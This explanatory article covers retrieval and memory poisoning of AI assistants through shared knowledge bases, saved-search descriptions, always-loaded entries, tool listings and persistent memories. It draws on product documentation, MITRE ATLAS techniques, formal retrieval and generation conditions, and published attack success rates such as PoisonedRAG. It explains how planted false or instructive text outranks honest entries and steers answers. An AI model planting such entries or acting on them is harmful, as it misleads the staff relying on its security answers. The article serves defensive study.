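# Retrieval and memory poisoning of AI assistants through shared knowledge bases and configuration notes

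## How shared notes and libraries reach an AI assistant

Retrieval and memory poisoning means planting false or manipulative text in a store that an AI assistant later uses to answer questions. The assistant combines a large language model, which generates text by continuing its input, with ordinary software that selects that input. Companies connect assistants to material their staff have written, such as wiki pages, notes on detection rules, runbooks (step-by-step guides to handling an incident) and descriptions of saved searches. Some assistants also save their own notes from one conversation for use in later ones. Anyone who can write to one of these stores, or get the assistant to do so, can influence answers that other people receive later.

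In a hypothetical case, a security analyst saves a search that lists failed logins on the company's remote-access gateway and shares it with the team. In the description field, the analyst writes that failures from a certain range of addresses come from an approved vulnerability scanner and need no follow-up. This is false. Perhaps the analyst has something to hide, or an intruder is using the analyst's account. Weeks later, a colleague on the night shift asks the team's AI assistant whether anyone tried to break into the gateway that evening. The assistant finds the saved search, runs it, gets several hundred failures from that range and replies that they are scanner noise. The search works correctly, but the colleague never sees the description behind the assistant's answer.

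The description is usually called an *entry*, which is one item stored in a *knowledge base*, the store of texts from which an assistant draws material. A passage of a document, a rule note or a memory can also be an entry. The description is also a *configuration note*, which is written guidance attached to a tool, rule, project or repository and read by an assistant as instructions or background. An entry has no effect until software copies it into the *context*, which is all the text the model receives when it produces one answer. The context consists of the operator's standing instructions, the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, and any entries and tool results the software adds.

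*Retrieval poisoning* means placing false or manipulative entries in a knowledge base so that an assistant later retrieves and uses them. *Memory poisoning* means causing an assistant to keep false facts or unauthorised instructions in its own long-term notes. Both terms imply intent. An analyst who confused two address ranges by mistake would not be poisoning anything, though the assistant would handle the incorrect entry the same way as a deliberately false one.

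### From the entry to the answer

Many assistants that answer from a library use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software fetches relevant entries and adds them to the context before the model writes an answer. The entries are indexed well before anyone asks a question. After an author saves an entry, an indexing job splits it into passages if it is long and uses a separate model to turn each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. The job stores the embeddings and the passages in a vector database.

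When a question comes in, the software computes an embedding for it too and compares it with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity,

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

where q is the question's embedding and d is an entry's. The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The denominator divides out the lengths of the two lists, so the result depends only on their direction and runs from −1 to 1. In *top-k retrieval* the software takes the k entries with the highest scores, where k is usually a small number, and pastes their text into the context next to the question.

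A false description of the gateway search would score about the same as a true one, because both are about the gateway and the formula doesn't measure truth. The author's standing, the entry's age and whether anyone has checked it don't affect retrieval either, unless the system's builder adds them as separate conditions. Similarity does limit the range of questions an entry can affect. If the colleague had asked about disk space, the system probably wouldn't have retrieved the description. Indexing also creates a second copy of the text, so if someone corrects the original, the uncorrected copy stays in use until the next indexing run.

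Stored text can enter the context through RAG with embeddings, but some entries are included whatever the question. The model can also call a tool that lists stored objects, and the assistant can write a memory that it reads back later. Documentation for commercial products describes all four routes, which differ considerably in who can write the text and who is exposed to it.

### Similarity search

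Splunk, which Cisco owns, sells software that collects machine records such as logins and server errors and lets analysts search them. Its AI Assistant turns plain-English questions into searches in Splunk's query language, SPL. An optional feature called Context, formerly Personalization, gives the assistant details of the customer's own system. According to Splunk, daily scheduled jobs collect the names of indexes (the repositories that hold the records), source types and fields, together with logs of past searches, macros, lookups and data models. The jobs add this metadata to a knowledge base, along with AI-generated descriptions of it. When a user asks a question, the software adds the most relevant metadata to the prompt.

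Each Splunk deployment, or "stack", has its own knowledge base that no other stack can use. A bad entry can therefore put colleagues at risk, but it cannot reach another company's users by this route. Only administrators can switch Context on, and they do so for all users at once. Splunk's page on the data it collects lists Context as off by default for new installations, but a copy of that page on Splunk's preview site lists it as on. Full coverage of a large deployment can take up to two weeks, so a new object may not affect answers straight away.

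Splunk's role-based access control, which ties permissions to a person's role, keeps users from seeing data they aren't authorized to see. Under a stricter rule for search logs, the software retrieves a past search only for the user who ran it, so nobody can plant a search in a colleague's history just by running it. Role-based control does much less against poisoning, because the night-shift colleague is allowed to read the shared saved search, and checking a reader's permissions cannot establish whether the text is true.

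The documents give no evidence that the misleading description enters Splunk's knowledge base. Saved searches are among what Splunk calls knowledge objects, user-defined entities that enrich the data and that their creators can keep private or share. In the settings for Context, Splunk lists macros, data models, lookups, dashboards, reports and alerts as the knowledge objects it collects, but its account of the daily jobs names only macros, lookups and data models. It does not mention user-written descriptions in either place, only AI-generated ones.

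Splunk's sample records are more exact, and they agree:

| Object | Main fields in the sample record |
|---|---|
| Macro | title, definition, expanded search, arguments, app, user |
| Lookup | title, type, list of fields, app, user |
| Data model | name, display name, parent, lineage, search, fields, app, user |
| Past search | user, search string, count, roles |

None of these has a free-text description field, and there is no sample record for a saved search. Some doubt remains because Splunk summarises the macro, lookup and data-model records as "descriptions" of those objects, though the word probably refers to the records as a whole. On this evidence, there is no documented way for the analyst's sentence to get into Context.

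However, users do write some of the text that Context collects, such as macro titles and data model names. A title can mislead, just as a description can. If a macro's title wrongly suggested approved scanner traffic, the AI-generated description might repeat the claim more fluently. This is an inference from the documented steps, and Splunk has not reported it happening. It would matter for *provenance*, the record of who or what wrote an entry, when, and from which source, because readers of the generated description would not see that it drew on a person's wording.

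### Entries that load every time

An *always-loaded entry* goes into the context for every question, regardless of its similarity score. The clearest documented case is the AI assistant for security teams from Elastic, the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch. Elastic's *AI Assistant Knowledge Base* describes entries that are either a single document or an index of many documents. Each entry is set as private, which applies it only to the current user, or global, which applies it to all users in the same space (a separate working area in Elastic's web interface). If an entry is also marked "Required knowledge", the software includes it as context for every message from the users it applies to.

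An author can turn on either setting or both. If the analyst had put the claim about the scanner in an entry that was global and required, it would have been in the context for every colleague in the space, including those asking about something else. Elastic's field definitions show that both settings are off by default. Editing global entries also requires a separate privilege, so these entries tend to have few authors and many readers. Because of that wide readership, a single bad edit or one stolen account with that privilege does more harm.

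Elastic records who created each entry, who last updated it, and when. These fields help an investigator with a document that someone typed in by hand, but they are less useful for an index. Customers can fill an index with a web crawler, or with connectors to GitHub, Jira, Teams, Google Drive, Slack and email, and the assistant gains access to new material as the index changes. The entry's creator field then identifies the person who attached the index, but someone else may have written the Jira comment inside it, and that person may not need any privilege in the knowledge base. Anyone responsible for an *audit*, a deliberate review of stored entries and their origins to find and remove bad ones, would therefore have to trace the text back into Jira or Slack.

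The same store holds both facts and instructions. In Elastic's examples, users ask the assistant to remember the city of the company's main data centre and the template the team always uses for investigating threats. The software does not prompt the author to label each entry as a fact or an instruction.

Elastic has since deprecated this assistant in favour of Agent Builder. Elastic's *Compare Agent Builder and AI Assistant* explains that Agent Builder cannot access the old entries, though they remain available to users who switch back. These settings are being phased out, but the pattern is common, and coding assistants load instruction files from a repository in much the same way. Splunk has also moved towards this pattern with Teach AI, a beta feature introduced in version 2.0 of its assistant. Splunk's *Elevating Digital Resilience* explains that administrators use the feature to supply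 their organisation's own know-how and best practices. Few people can write this guidance, and it is meant to shape answers across the organisation.

### Tools that list stored objects

The running example depends most directly on tool calls. The software gives the model a list of functions, each with a short explanation. When the model produces a request for one, the software runs the function and adds the result to the context. Many products now do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. Cisco's *Splunk MCP Server* describes an MCP server for Splunk data and lists discovering saved searches as one of its core uses.

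The server's splunk_get_knowledge_objects function retrieves stored objects by type. Splunk's *MCP Server tools* lists seventeen supported types, including saved searches, alerts, macros, tags and data models. The platform tools are on by default. Another function runs a saved search by name, and Splunk recommends using the two together. In one sample prompt in Splunk's *Run Saved Search*, the user asks the assistant to list all saved searches and then run the one related to licence usage. The assistant follows the same sequence to answer the night-shift colleague's question. The model has only the text in the list to help it pick the right search.

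It is less clear how much text the list contains. Splunk names the object types that the function supports but not the fields it returns for each. Splunk's *Search endpoints*, a reference for programmers, lists a human-readable description among the values that Splunk returns for every saved search. If the listing function passed on all of those values, the model would receive the analyst's sentence. But Splunk does not state there that the function uses this source, and a caller can request only selected fields. An administrator could check whether Splunk's own server returns the description by calling the function once and reading the output.

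At least one other server certainly passes the descriptions of saved searches to the model. Developers outside Splunk wrote this MCP server for Splunk's software, and the catalogue page Glama's *list_saved_searches* reproduces the code of its listing function. The function returns the name, description and search string of every saved search. It takes no arguments, so the user's question does not narrow the list. The model therefore reads the analyst's description word for word, even if it does not resemble the question, as it would need to under top-k retrieval.

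Splunk describes saved searches as work that teams have "already reviewed and approved", and argues that running one can be more reliable than having the assistant write a new search. This is often true of the search string. According to Splunk, the function that runs saved searches validates the arguments and the search's name, refuses to run disabled searches, and returns an error if the user specifies the wrong app. None of these checks establishes that anyone reviewed the search, let alone its description. The assumption of approval makes the running example worse, because a colleague has reason to trust an answer based on a shared team search more than one the assistant improvised.

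People other than the owner of a saved search may be able to change its description. Splunk's *Fine-Grained Authorization for Saved Searches* introduces three capabilities that together let a role see and modify all saved searches, including the search string, description and time range, regardless of each search's permissions. No role has these capabilities by default, and Splunk advises customers to reserve them for highly trusted users. A team lead with these capabilities could correct the analyst's sentence without going to a full administrator. But only the owner can delete a saved search, so the team lead would have to transfer ownership before deleting it.

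Cisco says that the MCP server respects existing access controls and supports logging and input validation. In answers to customers' questions, Splunk says that its assistant also has guardrail checks against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a model's input. These measures address real problems, but a check that looks for commands would find nothing in the analyst's description, because it is an ordinary sentence about a scanner and contains no commands or code.

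Other tools bring in other kinds of shared writing. Splunk's assistant can use a subagent, a specialised helper, for the company's IT monitoring product. Splunk lists one tool for it that retrieves tickets, runbooks and escalation links, and another that compares an incident with earlier ones, including their fixes and "false-positive patterns". An old verdict that an alert was a false alarm can therefore influence how the assistant treats the next alert, which is close to the running example but with a ticket instead of a description. Cisco also suggests connecting a server for the wiki software Confluence alongside the Splunk server, which would let the assistant retrieve wiki pages by tool call too. In Elastic's *Agent Builder*, a user can open a chat with a detection rule of their choice already in the context, though somebody else may have written that rule.

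In Elastic's older assistant, someone who attaches an index to the knowledge base also writes a description of when the assistant should consult it. Elastic passes this text to the model as a tool description, so it influences which source the model chooses before any documents are fetched. A misleading description could steer the assistant away from a good source even if every indexed document were accurate.

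### Memories that the assistant writes

*Persistent memory* consists of facts, preferences or lessons that an assistant stores in one session and uses in later ones. In the simplest case, the user asks the assistant to remember something. With Elastic's assistant, a message that begins with "Remember" creates a private entry, which the software retrieves when it is relevant. "Always remember" makes the entry required knowledge, which the software includes in every later context for that user.

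Splunk's version, AI Memory, lets the assistant use saved memories in future chats, and users can view and manage them in a settings tab. The memories are free text, stored separately for each customer and user. Other products let the software decide more of what to save. Observe, which makes monitoring tools, has an assistant for engineers who keep services running. Observe's *AI SRE persistent memories* explains that the assistant automatically creates and updates memories when relevant, during or after a conversation, and retrieves them by semantic search, which looks for similar meaning. In Observe's example, an engineer investigates a server with an overloaded processor one week and asks the next week whether the problem persists, and the assistant finds the memory of the first investigation.

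All three companies keep such memories private to each user, at least by default, so the analyst can't write directly into the colleague's memory. The analyst's text can still get there indirectly. Suppose the colleague's assistant also writes memories automatically, and after the exchange about the gateway it stores the conclusion that failures from that range are scanner noise. The false claim is now in a second store, under the colleague's name. If someone corrects the saved search's description the next day, the memory remains, and the assistant may rely on it without consulting the saved search again.

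An outsider can also try to cause a memory write without access to any shared store. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes companies that try to plant favourable remarks about themselves in a user's assistant through instructions hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which the user triggers by clicking. Write permission therefore doesn't reliably show who can influence a memory, because the assistant does the writing and may base it on whatever it has just read.

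### Why reference text can act as an instruction

Developers train models to treat stored entries as material to consult and to follow instructions only from the user and the operator. This training has some success, but the design of language models does not guarantee the behaviour. Before the model runs, software joins the instructions, the question, the entries and the tool results into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes each next token from the whole sequence. Markers show where one part ends and another begins, but they are also part of the sequence, and the model's tendency to respect them comes from training. Language models in ordinary use have no separate channel for data, whereas databases can have one. With a parameterised query, a program sends the command and the data separately, so the database never executes a customer's name as a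 command, whatever characters the name contains.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes a technique called *False RAG Entry Injection* in ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. An attacker adds a passage to an ordinary entry, and the model treats that passage as a separate retrieved document. MITRE notes that this gets past data-monitoring tools, and that nobody can delete the false document directly because it exists only as part of the real one.

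Forbidding the assistant to follow instructions in stored entries would not solve the problem, because many legitimate entries, such as runbooks, are instructions. When an engineer asks how to restart a failed service, a good answer follows the steps in the runbook. The model would have to judge which instructions the organisation approves and which ones somebody has slipped in, and it often cannot tell from the wording alone. The running example is harder still, because the assistant believes a false statement from a source that is usually right, and there is no instruction for it to reject.

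In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in content that the assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user. A poisoned entry may contain such instructions or only false facts. Researchers usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the assistant does what the attacker intended. Percentages from different studies are seldom directly comparable because researchers define success differently in each study. Some may count every case in which the model repeats a false answer, while others count only those in which it carries out a forbidden action.

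### Training data, single sessions and the ATLAS entries

Training data poisoning happens at an earlier stage than retrieval poisoning. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* covers attackers who modify a dataset or its labels to embed vulnerabilities in models later trained on it. The damage is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it may affect everyone who uses the model, and repairing it may require retraining. Retrieval poisoning does not change the weights. It takes effect as soon as the software indexes or lists the poisoned entry, affects the people whose assistants read that store, and ends once someone has removed the entry and its copies. It is easier to undo in principle, and much easier to carry out, because an attacker only needs to be able to edit the store and does not need access to a training process.

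If an assistant reads a web page with hidden instructions, the page can distort that conversation, but a new conversation starts clean. Instructions planted in the description of a shared saved search come back whenever any colleague's assistant lists the search, even in unrelated conversations. The effect of a web page can also outlast the session if the page gets the assistant to store a note in memory.

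In MITRE ATLAS, *RAG Poisoning* (AML.T0070) is the injection of malicious content into data that a RAG system indexes. *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080) is the manipulation of the context that an agent's model uses. AML.T0080 covers manipulation of a single conversation thread as well as of memory, so the number alone does not establish that an attack persists. Its *Memory* sub-technique covers changes that carry over into future sessions, which MITRE says attackers can plant through direct or indirect prompt injection. A description that the assistant reads through a tool call fits *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099) better than AML.T0070 or AML.T0080, because AML.T0099 covers malicious content placed where an agent's tool will retrieve it.

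Security vendors have begun to attach these numbers to their alerts. Palo Alto Networks' *Unusual AI Knowledge Base Modification* alert cites AML.T0070 and covers knowledge bases in the Amazon and Google clouds. After a 30-day training period, it fires when an account that does not usually work with knowledge bases modifies one. Its severity is low unless the account also adds a new type of data source. The alert could catch an intruder who edits a library from an unfamiliar account, but it would not flag an analyst who edits shared entries every week.

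## Formal analysis: when a planted entry is retrieved and followed

A false entry in a shared library leaves most answers unchanged because the software doesn't fetch it for most questions, and when it does, the model may still answer correctly. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) formalizes both steps and shows that a library's total size does little to protect it. Later papers have built on this analysis.

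For a question Q and an entry T, the retriever computes a score

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)).

Here the model f_Q turns questions into embeddings, and the model f_T does the same for entries. Some retrievers use a single model for both. Sim is either cosine similarity or the dot product, which is cosine similarity without the division by the vectors' lengths. The software retrieves E(Q; D), the k entries in the knowledge base D with the highest scores. If an attacker adds a set of entries Γ (gamma), the software ranks D ∪ Γ, the old and new entries together.

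Suppose k = 3 and the three entries closest to the night-shift colleague's question about the gateway score 0.82, 0.78 and 0.74. The analyst then plants an entry that scores 0.86.

| Place | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.86 (planted) |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Not retrieved | everything lower | 0.74 and everything lower |

The entry that scored 0.74 drops out. If it held the correct list of scanner addresses, the context no longer includes the one text that contradicted the analyst. The planted entry didn't need to rank first, since a score of 0.75 would have pushed out the same entry. In general, ignoring ties, a single planted entry gets into the context if fewer than k existing entries score higher.

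That condition does not depend on the size of the library. Adding two million entries that all score below 0.74 would not affect whether it is met. A large library is harder to influence only if it holds more good entries on the subject, and many large libraries hold few. If the company had written just one page about the gateway, the second and third places might go to loosely related entries scoring 0.45 and 0.41. The analyst would then need to beat only 0.41, and almost any plain sentence about gateway logins would do that.

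Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked how well a standard test collection covers its questions. They took 50 questions from Natural Questions, whose library Zou and colleagues put at 2,681,468 texts, and examined the top five results for each with no attack under way. For most questions, fewer than three of the five were relevant. The sample is small and a language model judged the relevance, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

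Raising k gives the model more legitimate text to read but also makes a planted entry easier to retrieve. With k = 4 in the example, all three original entries stay in the context beside the planted one, which now has to outrank only the fourth-best existing entry. An attacker who can plant several entries can also fill the extra places. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question with k = 5, and found that the attack weakened once k exceeded the number planted.

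### The retrieval and generation conditions

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a planted entry P to produce the attacker's chosen answer, A:

- Retrieval condition: P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ). The software includes P among the k entries it fetches.
- Generation condition: LLM(Q, {P}) = A. The model gives the attacker's answer when P is the only entry it reads.

Getting a planted entry retrieved can conflict with getting the assistant to follow it. The easiest way for an entry to match a question closely is to repeat it, but a copy of the question contains no answer. When Zou and colleagues planted such copies, they filled all five retrieved places but produced the attacker's answer for only 3% of the Natural Questions test questions. Conversely, a persuasive false statement can be worded so differently from the question that the software never retrieves it. Zou and colleagues resolve the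 conflict by treating the planted text as two parts, one to match the question and the other to make the false claim.

The analyst hardly faces the conflict, because the sentence about the scanner is on the right subject and also supplies the wrong conclusion. Shared notes often contain both a subject and a conclusion, because people write them to answer the questions that colleagues will ask.

The generation condition is better read as a practical stand-in, though Zou and colleagues call both conditions necessary. The model seldom reads P alone. An entry that produces the attacker's answer in isolation may fail beside two entries that contradict it, and two planted entries might together imply something that neither implies by itself. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter criterion, under which the model must give the attacker's answer when the other retrieved texts are also in its context.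 Their attacker plants only one text per question, so that text has to outweigh the genuine ones. To do this, it presents the correct answer as outdated, so the attacker must know the correct answer beforehand.

The set E(Q; D) also has no order, but a real context does. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that poisoned documents often have limited effect when they rank too low, and that modern models sometimes resist poisoned context by correcting themselves. Narrowly meeting the retrieval condition may therefore not be enough for an attack to work.

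Both conditions apply to one question at a time. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) separately defines trigger-based poisoning, in which the planted text takes effect only for questions that contain a trigger. Someone who tested a library with ordinary questions could easily miss such an entry.

### Entries that skip the ranking

Let L be the set of always-loaded entries. The context for every question Q then contains L ∪ E(Q; D), so an entry in L always meets the retrieval condition. Because the entry doesn't need a high retrieval score or have to displace an honest entry, an attacker can write it purely to persuade.

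The generation condition still applies to each question. A required note about scanner addresses will probably not affect an answer about disk space, even though the model reads it. Always loading the note prevents the retriever from missing it when it matters, for instance because the colleague phrased a question about the gateway unusually.

When a tool lists every saved search with its description, the retrieval condition depends only on how often the model calls the tool.

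### Why planted text ranks highly

The formula allows a planted entry to outrank honest ones but doesn't explain why this should be easy. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation based on the geometry of embeddings. They studied dense retrievers, which compare embeddings, mainly on medical questions.

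Take a question q and an unrelated text p whose embeddings are nearly perpendicular, so that their dot product is small. Xian and colleagues found that joining the two texts gives an embedding of roughly

f(q ⊕ p) ≈ f(q) + v, with v · f(q) ≈ 0,

where ⊕ means joining the texts end to end and v is the shift that p causes. They call this *orthogonal augmentation*. Taking the dot product of both sides with f(q) gives

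f(q) · f(q ⊕ p) ≈ f(q) · f(q).

The combined text therefore scores about as well against the question as the question does against itself, almost regardless of what p contains. They measured this regularity in several retrievers but don't prove that every retriever must have it. The shifts they measured were between about 92° and 99° from the question's embedding, close to a right angle.

Honest entries score low enough against a question that a planted entry has plenty of room to outrank them. For Contriever, a widely used general-purpose retriever, the five best clean texts were at an average angle of about 70° from the question, and their dot products with the question were only about 15% to 28% of the question's product with itself. For MedCPT, a retriever trained on medical text, the angles were narrower, at 41° to 53°. The embeddings differ because a question and a textbook passage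 that answers it are different kinds of writing.

The argument is strongest for the dot product, which a perpendicular shift leaves unchanged. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the entry's embedding, which the shift increases. If v is as long as f(q), the combined text lies at 45° to the question and has a cosine of about 0.71. It still outranks a clean text at 70°, with a cosine of about 0.34, but not one at 41°, with a cosine of about 0.75. On this arithmetic, a retriever that places good answers close to their questions is harder to exploit, as long as good answers exist.

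Xian and colleagues assume an attacker who can add entries, can query the retriever and see the resulting embeddings, and knows the users' questions or close paraphrases of them. They justify the last assumption by noting that medical questions follow standard patterns. Questions about failed logins probably do too. They count an attack as successful when the planted text reaches the top two results, so their figures show how often the text is retrieved, not what a model would answer.

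Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, drop the assumption that the attacker knows the exact question. Their attacker has a sample of questions on a theme and wants a planted passage to appear in the top k for as many other questions on that theme as possible. The attacker can't read the library, so the scores to beat are unknown. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore replace the goal with a simpler one, a high average score over the n sample questions. Because the dot product is linear, that average equals a single dot product:

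(1/n) Σ f(qᵢ) · f(P) = [(1/n) Σ f(qᵢ)] · f(P).

The bracket on the right is the average of the questions' embeddings, and the best planted passage is the one whose embedding points towards it. A single passage can therefore be retrieved for many questions only if their embeddings lie close together. This matches the experiments, in which the attack needed at most about one planted passage per million in the library to appear in the top results for most questions about one concept, but far more for a broad mix of subjects. A team's questions about its gateway form a tight cluster, and an ordinary note about the gateway is already near the middle of it.

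Ben-Tov and Sharif assume the attacker has access to the retriever's internal weights, which is realistic for the many products that use openly published retrievers but much less so for others. The nine retrievers they tested differed widely in vulnerability. Retrievers that use the dot product were more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity. More anisotropic retrievers, whose embeddings crowd into one part of the available space, also tended to be more vulnerable. Contriever was abnormally vulnerable. Zou and colleagues use it by default, and it is one of the three retrievers Xian and colleagues tested, which affects how far their results apply to other retrievers.

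### What working systems change

The theory describes a single ranking by embeddings, but many products do more than that. BM25, a standard keyword search method, scores an entry by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. It does not depend on the geometry of embeddings, but a note that uses the same words as the question will still rank well. Some systems run both searches and merge the results. Depending on how the software merges them, a planted entry may need to rank high in both lists or in only one.

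With reranking, the software first fetches a longer list of candidates, then a second model reads each one together with the question and reorders the list. The planted entry has to reach the candidate list and still rank high after the reordering. This should weed out text that matches through a quirk of the embeddings but makes little sense. It does little against the analyst's description, which is false but relevant. Crafted text can also manipulate rerankers, and Ben-Tov and Sharif cite several earlier attacks of this kind.

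*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) places authorisation of retrieved knowledge alongside provenance controls on the store and the filtering of candidates before the model reads them. With authorisation, the software ranks only D_u, the entries that user u may read, so an entry planted outside D_u cannot reach that user. If the planted entry is inside D_u, though, authorisation can make it easier to retrieve. Suppose the colleague isn't allowed to read the entries that score 0.82 and 0.78, and the next two readable entries after 0.74 score 0.60 and 0.55. The score that the planted entry has to beat then falls from 0.74 to 0.55.

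How the software splits documents also matters. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* lists chunk size (the length of each passage) and chunk overlap among the settings that can concentrate, dilute or repeat planted content. A false sentence in a runbook has little influence on the embedding of a long passage but may dominate that of a short one. If neighbouring passages overlap, the same sentence may enter the index twice and take two of the k places.

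### Memory as a chain of writing, retrieval and use

The attackers described so far can add an entry directly. To poison a private memory, an attacker has to get the assistant to write the entry. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) formalises this as *sleeper memory poisoning*, in which a document causes the assistant to store a false memory about its user. The memory takes effect in a later session, when the document is gone.

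Let M be the stored memories and U the user's input, which consists of a request and any attached material. The memory writer W adds to the store:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M).

In a later session the user sends a new input U′. The retrieval mechanism R selects memories from the enlarged store, and the model G produces the answer y:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)).

If U* is an input that includes the attacker's document and m is the memory the attacker wants stored, the attack needs three things:

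1. Writing: m ∈ W(U*, M).
2. Retrieval: m ∈ R(U′, M′).
3. Use: the answer y serves the attacker's goal and not the user's.

The last two are the retrieval and generation conditions again, now for a store of memories. The same scheme covers a shared library, except that Zou and colleagues assume the writing step by letting the attacker insert texts. Pulipaka and colleagues' attacker uses instructions to cause the write, but the equations don't require instructions. They therefore also cover a false conclusion that the colleague's assistant saves after reading the analyst's description.

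Pulipaka and colleagues define success as the average, over documents, goals and later requests, of the product

I_inj × I_ret × I_use,

where each factor is 1 if its step succeeds and 0 if it fails. One failure makes the product zero. In terms of probabilities,

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | written and retrieved),

where the bar means "given that". With illustrative rates of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.70, the result is about 0.47. Out of 1,000 attempts, the assistant writes 950 memories, later retrieves 665 of them and acts on about 466. Three rates that each look high leave the attacker with slightly less than an even chance.

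The multiplication is valid only if each rate is measured over just the cases that passed the previous step. Suppose a researcher measured use over all later sessions in which the memory existed, including those where the software never fetched it. That rate would be 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Multiplying it by the earlier rates would give 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.49, or about 0.33, which counts the retrieval failures twice. The opposite mistake is to quote the use rate of 0.70 as the risk of the whole attack.

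The rates must also describe the same kinds of case. Pulipaka and colleagues measured the later steps separately from writing, partly because one model accepted only 15 memories in one group of tests, too few to estimate the later rates reliably. They report end-to-end rates separately. The choice of later requests also matters, since their retrieval rates were at least 90% for requests related to the memory and no more than 18% for unrelated ones.

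Some assistants put every stored memory into the context, a design Pulipaka and colleagues include in their tests. R then returns the whole store, so the retrieval rate is 1 and the memory is an always-loaded entry for that user. The use rate may fall below 0.70, because it now covers unrelated sessions, in which the model has little reason to act on the memory.

The figure of 0.47 is the chance of success in one later session, but a stored memory can come up in many. If the colleague asks three related questions in separate sessions and the outcomes are independent, the chance that the memory affects at least one answer is 0.95 × (1 − 0.51³), or about 0.82. Assuming independence overstates the attacker's chance, because a model that ignores a memory once will tend to ignore it again when the question is similar. The chance cannot rise above 0.95, the rate at which the assistant wrote the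 memory, no matter how many sessions follow.

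## Laboratory tests on libraries of documents, rules and runbooks

Experiments measure how often a planted entry meets the retrieval and generation conditions and changes an answer. In a typical test, researchers copy a library, add false texts, ask an assistant a fixed list of questions and count the answers that serve the attacker. The first tests used encyclopaedia articles and factual questions. Several from 2026 use material much closer to the analyst's note, such as policy rules, runbooks and descriptions of security flaws.

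### From retrieved passages to false answers

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested only the retrieval step in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. They generated passages designed to rank highly for many questions at once, and counted an attack as successful if one appeared among the top results. Planting up to 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the library, worked for more than half of the questions even against the retrievers that were harder to attack. The same passages also worked in libraries on other subjects, such as financial documents and online forums. However, *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes that the original method assumes access to a complete set of training questions.

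These passages were close to random characters, so they could push useful results out of the context but could not convey a particular false claim. Zou and colleagues later ran the same attack against complete question-answering systems. The retriever fetched the passages almost every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 1% to 3% of the questions.

Their own attack, PoisonedRAG, aims at the answer. The attacker cannot read the library, and cannot query the answering model or inspect its parameters. In the "black-box" version the retriever is equally closed to the attacker, while in the "white-box" version the attacker can read the retriever's parameters. Zou and colleagues chose 100 factual questions from each of three public collections, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. The libraries ranged from the 2.7 million texts of Natural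 Questions to 8.8 million in MS MARCO. With PaLM 2 as the answering model, they compared these kinds of planted text:

| Planted text | Retrieved places filled, Natural Questions | Success, Natural Questions | Success, HotpotQA | Success, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the question | 100% | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| Near-random passage | 99% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% | 93% | 71% |
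| False statement alone | 48% | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 96% | 97% | 99% | 91% |

The false statement alone most closely matches the analyst's description, because nobody has adapted it to the retriever. On HotpotQA it worked for every question. On the other two collections the software often failed to retrieve it, and PoisonedRAG did better mainly because its text was retrieved more often. Access to the retriever's parameters added little. The white-box version, which had this access, matched the black-box version's 97% on Natural Questions and did slightly worse on HotpotQA, at 94%. A company therefore gains little protection by keeping its choice of retriever secret.

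Without an attack, the system answered 70% of the Natural Questions set correctly, so many of the successful attacks replaced answers that would have been right. Across eight answering models, all from 2023 or earlier, the black-box attack's success rate on that set ranged from 88% to 97%. The researchers counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the reply, which slightly overcounts successes. When they judged the replies by hand, the rate for GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%.

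The attack was less effective against an agent that searches in several steps before it answers, succeeding 72% of the time on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO. A larger library made almost no difference, as expected from the formal analysis. With 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded for 95% of the Natural Questions set.

The main weakness of the headline result is that the five planted texts could fill all five retrieval slots, so the model usually received almost no other text.

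Zhang and colleagues removed that advantage, since their single planted text shared the five places with four others. They used the same three collections with newer models. On Natural Questions, the software retrieved the single text for 98% or 99% of the questions under both their attack and black-box PoisonedRAG, so the difference between the two arose in the answering step:

| Answering model | PoisonedRAG, one text | Zhang and colleagues' attack, one text |
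|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 89% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 58% | 94% |

An attacker therefore doesn't need to outnumber the honest texts. This makes the threat more realistic for a shared library, where one person edits one note and a reviewer looking for groups of similar entries would find nothing. Retrieving more texts may not dilute a false entry either, because the attack succeeded about as often when the researchers raised the number of retrieved texts from 5 to 30.

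Adding correct texts still helped, though unevenly. When Zhang and colleagues did this, PoisonedRAG's success rate with one planted text fell from 69% to 14%, while their own attack's fell only from 97% to 80%. Their planted text describes the correct answer as outdated, which discredits the correct texts in advance. An insider such as the analyst would know enough to write a text like this.

### Sixty rules and three places in the context

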